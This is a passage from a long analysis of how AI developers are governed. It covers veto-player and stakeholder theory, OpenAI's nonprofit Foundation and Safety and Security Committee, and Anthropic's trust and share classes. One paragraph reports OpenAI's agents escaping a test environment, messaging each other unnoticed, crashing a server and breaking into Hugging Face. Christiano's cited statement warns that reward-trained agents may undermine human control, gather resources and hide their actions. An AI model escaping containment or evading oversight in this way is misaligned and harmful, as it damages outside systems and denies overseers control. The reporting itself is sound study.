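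Magill and colleagues prove more generally that a company large enough to affect prices or wages spends too little on preventing its own failures if it maximises profit. They propose that managers instead maximise total surplus, which is profit plus what customers would have paid above the price plus what workers earn above the least they would have accepted. If there is only one such company, and all its customers and workers are alike, this produces the best possible outcome and ends monopoly pricing. If there are competitors, a company that maximises total surplus spends too much on avoiding failure, because it ignores that rivals would serve some of its customers if it failed. Giving customers and workers slightly less weight than shareholders then usually improves the outcome.

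In the release example, a three-month delay costs $2.4 billion and cuts the risk of an accident by three percentage points. The accident would cost the company $20 billion and everyone else $80 billion. Suppose that $30 billion of the outside harm would fall on customers and employees. A company that followed the total-surplus rule would count $50 billion of harm. Cutting the risk of that harm by three percentage points is worth $1.5 billion, less than the delay costs, so the company would release the model. It would wait only if customers and employees would bear more than $60 billion of the $80 billion. The actual threshold would be higher, because the company would also have to count what customers lose by going without the model during the delay.

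Magill and colleagues deliberately exclude strangers from the groups that managers should serve. They think managers can serve only groups close enough to the company for someone to measure their gains, and that governments can deal better with widespread harm. Their rule could lead to a much safer choice than profit alone when a model might destroy its own users' data, but it would make little difference when a model might help a terrorist attack strangers.

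### Five controllers and one release

None of these theories gives a number for how much a controlling group cares about strangers. Suppose a controller counts each dollar of outside harm at a weight w, while counting each dollar the company gains or loses in full. The controller prefers to delay if

0.03 × (20 + 80w) > 2.4

with all amounts in billions of dollars. This holds when w is above 0.75, the same threshold as for the ethical shareholders in Hart and Zingales's model. The table applies it to five controllers with invented weights.

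| Controller | Weight on outside harm (w) | Value of the lower risk | Net gain from delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investors | 0 | $0.60 billion | −$1.80 billion |
| Employees | 0.3 | $1.32 billion | −$1.08 billion |
| Founder | 0.5 | $1.80 billion | −$0.60 billion |
| State | 0.8 | $2.52 billion | $0.12 billion |
| Nonprofit | 1 | $3.00 billion | $0.60 billion |

If each controller has one vote, the company releases the model by three votes to two. The founder is the median voter, so the result would change if the founder's weight rose above 0.75 or the delay cost less than $1.8 billion. If the nonprofit or the state can veto the release, the company waits.

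Any ranking of the controllers by how much they care about an accident is a guess. A government that wants to beat a foreign rival may care less than the company's own staff, and employees who joined to work on safety may care more than the founder. Replacing one controller with another can therefore change the decision even if the model, the market and the risk stay the same.

### What a veto protects

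The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a general theory of vetoes in government in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the status quo can change. Adding a veto player can make change harder but never easier, because the new player may reject some of the changes that all the existing players prefer to the status quo and cannot add any. Vetoes matter most when their holders want very different things. If an existing veto player already objects to everything the new one would reject, the new veto has no effect. In the example, the nonprofit opposes a release whenever the state does, so giving the state a veto would change nothing.

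Tsebelis's result is about change, so whether it favours safety depends on the default. A single objector can block a release that needs everyone's approval, but can also force one if the model launches on a fixed date unless everyone agrees to postpone it. The next table gives the highest price at which the five controllers would accept a delay under different rules.

| Rule | The company waits if the delay costs less than |
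| --- | --- |
| Investors decide alone | $0.6 billion |
| Majority of the five | $1.8 billion |
| All five must approve a release | $3.0 billion |
| All five must approve a delay | $0.6 billion |

When a delay costs $2.4 billion, only the third rule holds the model back. The last rule has as many vetoes, but it gives the same result as letting the investors decide.

Launching a model changes what happens when a company's controlling groups cannot agree, because a model that would have stayed unreleased without their approval now stays available until they approve a withdrawal. If withdrawal requires the same five signatures as the launch, the company may find it very hard to act on a fault that users discover in the first week. A deadline can also make release the default. If a safety committee has ten days to object and silence counts as consent, a committee that cannot agree has in effect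 approved the launch.

If a rival's launch doubled the cost of the delay to $4.8 billion, as in the earlier version of the example, even the nonprofit would prefer to release the model, so no rule would hold it back.

### Why a veto may go unused

The nonprofit in the example values the delay at only $0.6 billion more than it costs. Suppose employees threaten to resign if the nonprofit uses its veto, and their departure would cost the company $1 billion. By its own estimate, the nonprofit would then be $0.4 billion worse off if it vetoed the release, so it allows the release. The threat can work even if the nonprofit doubts that the employees would follow through. If a mass resignation would cost $3 billion, the nonprofit gives way when it thinks the chance of one is above 20%. In the best-known case of such a threat, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in November 2023 after the board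 dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive.

The same threat has less effect on investors, who gain $1.8 billion from releasing the model immediately. To get investors to accept a delay, employees would have to threaten a loss three times as large as the one needed to get the nonprofit to accept a release.

The nonprofit is easy to pressure because it counts the company's money at full value, perhaps because its own income depends on the company's profits. If it counted that money at half its value, it would gain $1.5 billion from the delay, and the staff would have to threaten a loss of more than $3 billion to change its decision. A mission guardian (a body that can put the mission ahead of investors' returns) is therefore harder to pressure if it has little financial interest in the company, but it may also underrate losses that would ruin the company and its safety work.

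A compromise can also make a veto unnecessary. Suppose the company could release the model only to customers it had vetted. Compared with a full release, this would cost the company $0.5 billion and prevent $1.2 billion of expected outside harm, half as much as the delay would. To the nonprofit, the limited release is worth $0.7 billion more than a full release, while the delay is worth only $0.6 billion more. Investors would lose $0.5 billion instead of $1.8 billion. All five controllers prefer the limited release to the delay, and three prefer it to a full release. An outsider would see no veto and might wrongly conclude that the veto power had no effect.

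This compromise can win only if someone proposes it. Executives usually write the proposal, and they know more about the model than a committee that meets a few times a year. A committee without its own test results has to judge each release by whether the releases executives favour are usually good for the mission. If it thinks they are, it will approve nearly all of them, and the executives will have the real control even though the committee can formally refuse.

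### Goals that nobody can measure

Tirole's *Corporate Governance* (2001) raises three objections to running a company for all its stakeholders. Investors may refuse to fund the company because it can promise them less of its profit. The groups that control it may deadlock. And its managers have no clear mission, which makes them hard to monitor. Defenders of a single measurable goal also make this last objection.

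Leading AI developers have raised money without much trouble, even where investors have only a limited say in choosing directors, as at Anthropic. This is perhaps because investors expect large profits, and a weaker company would probably have to give up more control to raise money. Deadlock between the controlling groups before a launch keeps a doubtful model off the market, but deadlock can also delay a repair to a model already in use.

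The objection about measurement is harder to answer. Magill and colleagues reply that their sum gives managers a definite goal, and they suggest observing it by having a company issue tradable rights to buy its product and to work for it. The price of each right would show what customers and workers gain from the company. Holders would also vote, so they could replace managers who neglected them. Magill and colleagues admit that a price would show only what the right is worth to the holder who values it least, which is a poor guide if holders value it very differently. They also find that managers who could secretly divert money would need a larger bonus to keep them honest than they would in a company run for profit. And the market would not help with strangers, who would have no rights to sell. Published limits on what a model may do in tests are a cruder measure, but a board can at least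 check whether a model stays within them.

Tirole accepts that shareholder value biases decisions against groups other than shareholders, and considers remedies such as contract terms, the option to leave and wider fiduciary duties. Black (2017), in *Jean Tirole's Core Contradiction of Corporate Governance*, quotes Tirole as writing that economists implicitly assume that powerful contracts or laws protect everyone except investors. Black considers this assumption an article of faith, and Hansmann and Kraakman's case for shareholder control has the same weakness.

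### Managers who answer to nobody

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, want to protect stakeholders but think stakeholder governance is the wrong way to do it. They argue that its supporters seldom say who counts as a stakeholder or how to settle conflicts between stakeholders and shareholders, and leave both questions to corporate leaders. Those leaders' pay and career prospects give them strong incentives to favour shareholders whenever the interests clash. Bebchuk and Tallarita therefore expect talk of stakeholders to change little in practice, except to give leaders an excuse to resist shareholders who criticise poor performance.

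Their main evidence concerns the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, whose members promised in August 2019 to deliver value to all stakeholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita surveyed the companies that joined and found that most chief executives had not consulted their boards before or after signing. The companies' governance guidelines mostly still put shareholders first. This fits their view that the statement was largely for show, although a chief executive might also have skipped the board because the company already treated its stakeholders well.

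They also fear that such promises will delay laws that would protect people properly. Events in AI only partly support this fear. A government could easily treat the voluntary accord of September 2026 as a substitute for regulation, but Amodei, whose company signed it, still wants mandatory testing.

Colin Mayer, an Oxford professor who defends stakeholder governance, replied that Bebchuk and Tallarita had asked which arrangement is most profitable when they should have asked which is best for society. Bebchuk and Tallarita answered that they had asked which is best for society, and had concluded that stakeholder governance would fail to help it. Blair and Stout offer a different defence. They concede that an independent board makes managers harder to control, but argue that even if a careless board wastes half of what the team produces, the team may still gain if its members would not otherwise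 have committed themselves at all.

Bebchuk and Tallarita's point about incentives applies less when a nonprofit or trust chooses a developer's directors, because those directors don't need to please shareholders to keep their seats. Their point about accountability applies more, because the people who make a bad release decision may face no consequences if trustees choose the directors and nobody outside chooses the trustees.

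### Where the predictions differ

Many decisions are consistent with both these accounts and shareholder primacy. For example, any of them could explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The table lists situations in which a company should act differently depending on which explanation is right.

| Situation | Shareholder primacy | Another account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A delay costs the company more than it saves, and an accident would hurt only strangers | Release | Veto players: delay, if someone who cares enough about strangers must approve the release |
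| Nearly all the outside harm would fall on customers and employees who would neither leave nor sue | Release | Total surplus: delay, if their expected losses outweigh the cost |
| Another developer has an accident that reveals nothing new about the company's own risks or costs | No change | Cyert and March: more caution for a while, until executives turn to another target |
| Researchers who oppose a release would cost less to lose than the release would earn | Release and let them go | Blair and Stout: look for terms that keep them, at some cost to shareholders |
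| New owners with different views take control, while costs and risks stay the same | No change | Hansmann: a different decision, if the median owner has changed |
| Withdrawing a faulty model would save shareholders money, but one controlling group objects | Withdraw it | Veto players: keep it available, if withdrawal needs that group's consent |

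## Control by a nonprofit: OpenAI

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation (PBC) that runs the business. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can veto releases. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and took its present form in October 2025.

### From charity to capped-profit company

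OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware in December 2015, set up a corporation without stock, so it had no shareholders to elect directors or receive profits. According to Mint, OpenAI's original purpose was to benefit society by making its research public and free of royalties.

Developing large models required far more money, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment while the nonprofit stayed in control. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024. In exchange, OpenAI promised it a share of future profits, capped at 100 times its initial investment. Profits above the cap would go to the nonprofit, as Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* explains.

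Microsoft got no seat on the nonprofit's board. The subsidiary's operating agreement put OpenAI's charitable mission above all else, according to a May 2025 letter from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by legal advocates and former OpenAI staff. The nonprofit also kept the right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided never to sell it.

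Investors had little formal power under this structure, but they could attach conditions to their money. In late 2024 they provided $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a business in which they could own shares, with no cap on profits. The nonprofit's board had formal power but found it hard to use. It dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he returned within days.

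### How two attorneys general changed the plan

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to hand its operations to a new public benefit corporation (PBC). The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder with no special say over AI safety, and would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

Two state attorneys general could object. Rob Bonta of California supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Kathy Jennings of Delaware represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Under pressure from both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) said it was complying fully with its legal obligations and that many of its critics'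 arguments would fail under "a fair account of the facts".

In *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, Dorff and Whitmer (2025) warned that the new plan was still too weak. Even directors chosen by a nonprofit may lawfully put a PBC's profit before its purpose. Dorff and Whitmer wanted the company's charter to put the mission first in every decision, and they wanted someone independent to be able to enforce it. OpenAI eventually agreed to put the mission first only in safety and security decisions.

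The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The table follows the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 proposal | Since October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Management-level control | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors and can veto on safety and security |
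| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No, beyond the powers above |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

The Not For Private Gain campaign considers the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original proposal. Campaign member Tyler Whitmer calls the end of exclusive nonprofit control over AGI a "poignant loss" in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*.

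### Who owns OpenAI Group

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held about 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

The Foundation is entitled to about a quarter of any dividends, but it alone appoints the directors, through its special Class N shares. Fortune (2026) describes the nonprofit as having given up 74% of its control, which confuses economic rights with control rights.

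The Foundation's percentage stake has probably fallen since. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If the whole sum bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to 22.3% (26% × 730/852), worth about $190 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) gives this as an estimate because OpenAI has not said how much of the money went into new shares.

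The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The New York Times, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), reported that these holdings made it the largest charity in the United States. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025.

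The Foundation owns 26% of the company, so it has a financial reason to dislike delays: it would bear about $0.6 billion of the $2.4 billion cost in the earlier example. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant strengthens this incentive by rewarding rapid growth, and might bias the SSC's decisions. The committee cannot lawfully take the money into account, but its members know that a slower company would leave the Foundation less to spend on charitable work.

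### What Microsoft gets and what it can block

Microsoft was once the only company that could sell OpenAI's technology to businesses, and OpenAI could run only on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft gave up its cloud exclusivity in the October 2025 deal, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that OpenAI has built AGI, whichever comes first. Its other rights to OpenAI's technology now cover AGI, but it has no rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware.

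OpenAI reportedly also pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, although neither company has confirmed the figure. Microsoft took in $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, nearly 11% of its total revenue, according to Ámbito. Microsoft therefore has a strong interest in OpenAI's releases, but it has no right to approve or stop them.

Microsoft cannot appoint directors either, but it can help remove them. Shareholders can dismiss directors of OpenAI Group by a two-thirds vote, though those other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share counts equally and the Foundation opposes a removal, the other shareholders, who together hold 74% of the shares, need about 90% of their own votes to pass it, which they cannot reach without Microsoft. The Foundation would still choose the replacement, so this power is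 better suited to punishing a director than to taking over the board.

### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) set out the conditions of the restructuring in a memorandum dated 27 October 2025. Delaware's conditions, announced the next day, are nearly the same.

While the Foundation holds its Class N shares, its board alone can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. Only that board can decide to give up the shares. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell the company or its material assets, or issue more Class N shares. It also needs approval to create most other kinds of shares that can vote on directors, or to amend its charter in ways that particularly harm the Class N holder.

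On safety and security, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest. In the earlier example, an ordinary PBC's board could weigh shareholders' loss from the delay against the lower risk of an accident, but OpenAI Group's directors would have to disregard that loss.

Under the clause, a director could still argue in good faith that delaying a release would harm the mission, either by reducing the revenue that pays for safety research or by letting a less careful rival take the lead. The clause also applies only to "safety and security issues", and OpenAI has not published what it thinks these include. Not For Private Gain criticises the clause for not explicitly covering other decisions where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

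OpenAI must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the company's legal charter. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain points out that this promise is not legally binding because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

The Foundation must give Bonta's office at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the Group's mission, a material reduction in Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. His office can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. Members of one Foundation board committee must be available to meet his staff twice a year, and the Group's senior managers must be available every quarter. Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of significant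 governance changes. No clause requires OpenAI to notify either attorney general before it releases a model.

### Who can enforce the promises

The memorandum applies only to the attorney general and OpenAI, so users, employees and rival companies cannot sue under it. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines, and it can end only if both sides agree in writing.

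Jennings can also represent the nonprofit's beneficiaries. Not For Private Gain argues that either attorney general could intervene if the Foundation kept directors who undermined the mission, or if the SSC allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. The attorney general would have to show that the Foundation's directors had breached their duties, which would be hard if the SSC had read the test results and made a defensible judgement.

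| Promise | Who can enforce it |
| --- | --- |
| The Foundation appoints and removes the Group's directors | The Foundation, through its Class N shares; both attorneys general |
| The Group's directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The Foundation, by removing directors; both attorneys general |
| The SSC can halt a release | The Foundation, through its contract with the Group; both attorneys general |
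| The Group supplies the Foundation with staff and resources | The Foundation's board, which has the final word on what is reasonable; both attorneys general |
| A second director serves only the Foundation | Both attorneys general |
| 21 days' notice of major changes | Both attorneys general, though only California's covers a move of headquarters |
| Regular meetings and a yearly public report | Both attorneys general |

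Enforcing OpenAI's safety framework is a separate problem. Under SB 53, California's AI safety law, a developer that breaks its own published framework can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with that law. The campaign Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the company's older Preparedness Framework. For example, it mostly covers models that OpenAI deploys externally, and it omits the promise to stop further development of a model that reaches critical capabilities. The campaign doubts OpenAI's commitment to what the newer document leaves out.

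### The missing word "safely"

In its tax filings for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024, submitted in late 2025, gives the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The OpenAI Foundation uses almost the same words on its website.

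Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, noticed the change and wrote about it in an article that The Fletcher School at Tufts University and Mint both carry. He believes it shows that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety. He also expects it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it.

The change probably has less legal effect than Ebrahim suggests. The memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not the one in its tax forms, and leaves it unchanged. The Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI. The rule that directors consider only the mission on safety matters is also more specific than the word "safely". But on other matters, the Group's directors may now weigh financial returns against the mission, so the removal of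 "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" reflects a real change.

### How the Safety and Security Committee works

The SSC oversees how OpenAI and the companies it controls manage safety and security when they develop and deploy models. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even when a model's measured risk is within OpenAI's own thresholds for release. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had not updated between April 2025 and September 2026, did not mention this power.

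The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers, so outsiders can't tell whether a release can go ahead if the committee says nothing.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the committee. He sits on the Foundation's board but not on the Group's. He may attend all meetings of the Group's board and its committees, and must receive everything its directors regularly receive, plus any further safety information they get. This access doesn't help if managers fail to inform the board.

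The other members are part-time directors too. The Foundation can ask the Group for staff and access to models at no charge, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone was overseeing the company full time. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only that March, mostly for grant-making and general operations, and still had no chief executive.

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in May 2026. He said that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that its requests for information or more data before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He reported no pushback. That could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that it has asked only for delays that did little harm to the business. Without knowing which models it delayed, for how long and why, outsiders cannot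 tell whether a company run for its shareholders would have accepted the same delays.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had noticed agents exchanging messages as early as May but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed it and resumed testing three days later. It is unclear whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) about these warning signs before the attack.

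The models were still in testing, so stopping a release would not have prevented this. The SSC could have required safeguards during testing, but only if it knew about the danger. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. Not For Private Gain doubts that part-time directors have the capacity to do this well.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and the SSC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He calls these subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

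He gives two main reasons for his concern. The first is that AI may soon do all AI research. OpenAI has predicted this could be possible within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take from several months to several years. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, which could make further improvements. He argues that this could bring more progress in algorithms within six months than in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind current language models.

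Christiano's other reason is that developers train AI agents by rewarding them for success and letting them seek as much reward as they can. This could lead agents to undermine human control, acquire resources and hide what they have done. He thinks recent incidents show the danger is more than theoretical.

He doesn't believe OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce it significantly by improving its safeguards, slowing development where necessary and sharing evidence about risks. He writes that his decision neither endorses nor criticises OpenAI's safety practices, and he wants the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

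Christiano's appointment also met a deadline. Delaware had given the Foundation a year from the restructuring to have at least two directors who did not sit on the Group's board, and before his appointment Kolter was the only one. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair ("NFP" is the nonprofit). Read strictly, that could mean someone who was already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025 and would leave the Group's board. But even the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical advocacy document from November 2026, accepts that Christiano satisfies the memorandum, though it suspects that OpenAI appointed him for publicity after the Hugging Face attack. The committee gained a member who can assess technical evidence himself and has publicly given a high estimate of the risk.

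### The same people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. As directors of the Foundation they must serve the mission, and as directors of the Group they must also consider shareholders, except on safety and security. If the Group's board signed a contract that was good for profits but bad for the mission, the Foundation's remedy would be to remove the directors who approved it, but most of those voting on the removal would be those same directors.

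*Not For Private Gain* argues that if these directors put the company first, the Foundation's power over appointments would do little more than protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony weakens that claim, at least for releases. The *Report Card* concludes from OpenAI's first year under the agreement that it was never realistic to expect the company to put its mission ahead of profit.

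OpenAI replies that shared directors keep the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success aligned and avoid "fragmented governance". This is partly right, because a wholly separate board would know less about the business, and its disputes with the Group's board could delay urgent safety work as well as releases. But these benefits don't require nine shared directors. The Foundation could learn much of what it needs through observers, as it already does through Kolter.

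The attorneys general accepted the overlap on the conditions that directors who serve on both boards take yearly training on their duties to each, and that most of the Group's directors be independent. The training may remind directors whom they serve, but it can't remove a conflict between the two roles. Jennings said that OpenAI had agreed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security", and that she and Bonta had a continuing duty to hold it accountable. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on the company, and according to the *Report Card*, his office is investigating the Hugging Face attack.

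### What Musk v. Altman revealed

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, took the company and Altman to trial in federal court in California in 2026. The attorneys general's acceptance of the restructuring had not settled his claims, because the memorandum expressly leaves other litigation unaffected. In September, months after the testimony, the Foundation still held its Class N shares and OpenAI Group had not amended its charter.

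Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the PBC, testified at the trial that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His description fits the Foundation's staffing, but it omits the oversight role that OpenAI had promised two states the nonprofit would keep.

Evidence from the case also showed how many business interests OpenAI's leaders have outside the company. The *Report Card* lists these examples:

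- About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo hold shares.
- Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which has been in talks to sell power to OpenAI.
- Taylor runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots using OpenAI's models.

Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine his dealings before OpenAI goes public.

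The *Report Card* calls this a pattern of self-dealing. The holdings establish conflicts of interest, but do not by themselves prove that OpenAI paid too much or that a director with a stake in the deal decided its terms. They could still affect releases, because a director whose other company sells computing power or power stations to OpenAI gains when OpenAI grows, even if he owns no OpenAI shares.

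Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of the six, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July 2026 and run financial companies that are customers of OpenAI. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board may still meet the requirement for an independent majority. The memorandum lets the Group's own board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's judgement.

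### The planned stock-market listing

On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. It announced this because it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed a similar step a week earlier, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026) noted. In August, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

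Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will survive the listing. The Group could not weaken the Class N shares without the Foundation's approval, and the Foundation would have to notify Bonta's office 21 days before approving the change. It must also notify him before any material change to the SSC's authority. These rules protect the Foundation more from outside investors than from its own directors, who could agree to give up some of its powers to make the shares easier to sell, unless an attorney general went to court to stop them.

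Selling new shares would also make it somewhat easier for other shareholders to remove directors. Suppose the Foundation owns 22.3% before the listing and the company sells new shares that make up a tenth of all shares after the sale. The Foundation's stake would fall to about 20%, and the other shareholders would need about 83% of their combined votes to remove a director against its wishes, compared with 90% when the restructuring closed. The Foundation would keep its sole right to appoint directors, because that right depends on its Class N shares.

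## Control shared by a trust and founders: Anthropic

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects most of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders control most other shareholder votes through Founder LLC. Neither the trust nor the co-founders can veto a release, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can, so both have to act through the board.

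### Why Anthropic chose a trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, it explained why being a public benefit corporation (PBC) was not enough. Shareholders normally elect a PBC's directors, so directors face few consequences for neglecting the public. Anthropic wanted some of its directors to answer to people who would make no money from the company.

Anthropic's trust can elect directors, but it owns only a single share that pays nothing, so it doesn't lose money when a release is delayed. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that also elects directors, does lose money from delays because it owns about a quarter of OpenAI Group. Anthropic's design also left the profits to investors and staff, which probably made it easier to raise money than under the cap on investor returns that OpenAI had at the time.

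At first the trust could choose only a minority of the board, but Anthropic promised that it would be able to choose a majority within four years. Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the trust, puts the deadline at September 2027. The trust's appointees became a majority before then, on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis.

Anthropic published seven drafts of its prospectus. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) found no founder share in the first, which left control with the trust. A later draft added a share that gives the founders 50.1% of general votes, with no expiry date. In 2023 the founders had promised the trust a board majority, and they delivered it in April 2026. The new share gave them a counterweight to the trust before the company listed.

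According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust is meant to have five trustees, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health. Anthropic has also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve.

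### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus as it stood on 17 November, calls the company's structure "novel". The structure divides votes and profits among five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share on general matters, 49.9% in total | Yes |
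| N | Google, Amazon and other business partners; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who form a majority of the board | None |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

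A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Google sold its stake on the open market, the buyers would get votes that Google never had. But they would share in the same 49.9%, so the sale would dilute other investors' votes but not the founders'.

Business partners without votes can still influence Anthropic through money. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which gives Anthropic a reason to keep releasing products. This pressure has eased somewhat. Google bought about $10 billion of shares at the listing, and in return the further financing Anthropic could request from it fell from $20 billion to $10 billion, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

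Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, also bought about $1 billion of shares and has offered to lend it money for the rent. The loans carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion and repaid nothing for three years, it would owe about $54 billion. Heavy borrowing from Broadcom would therefore make a long delay to Anthropic's models more expensive for the company.

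### How seven founders cast 50.1% of the votes

The members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs three other members to agree with him. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a summary of the final prospectus, adds that some decisions require more than a simple majority.

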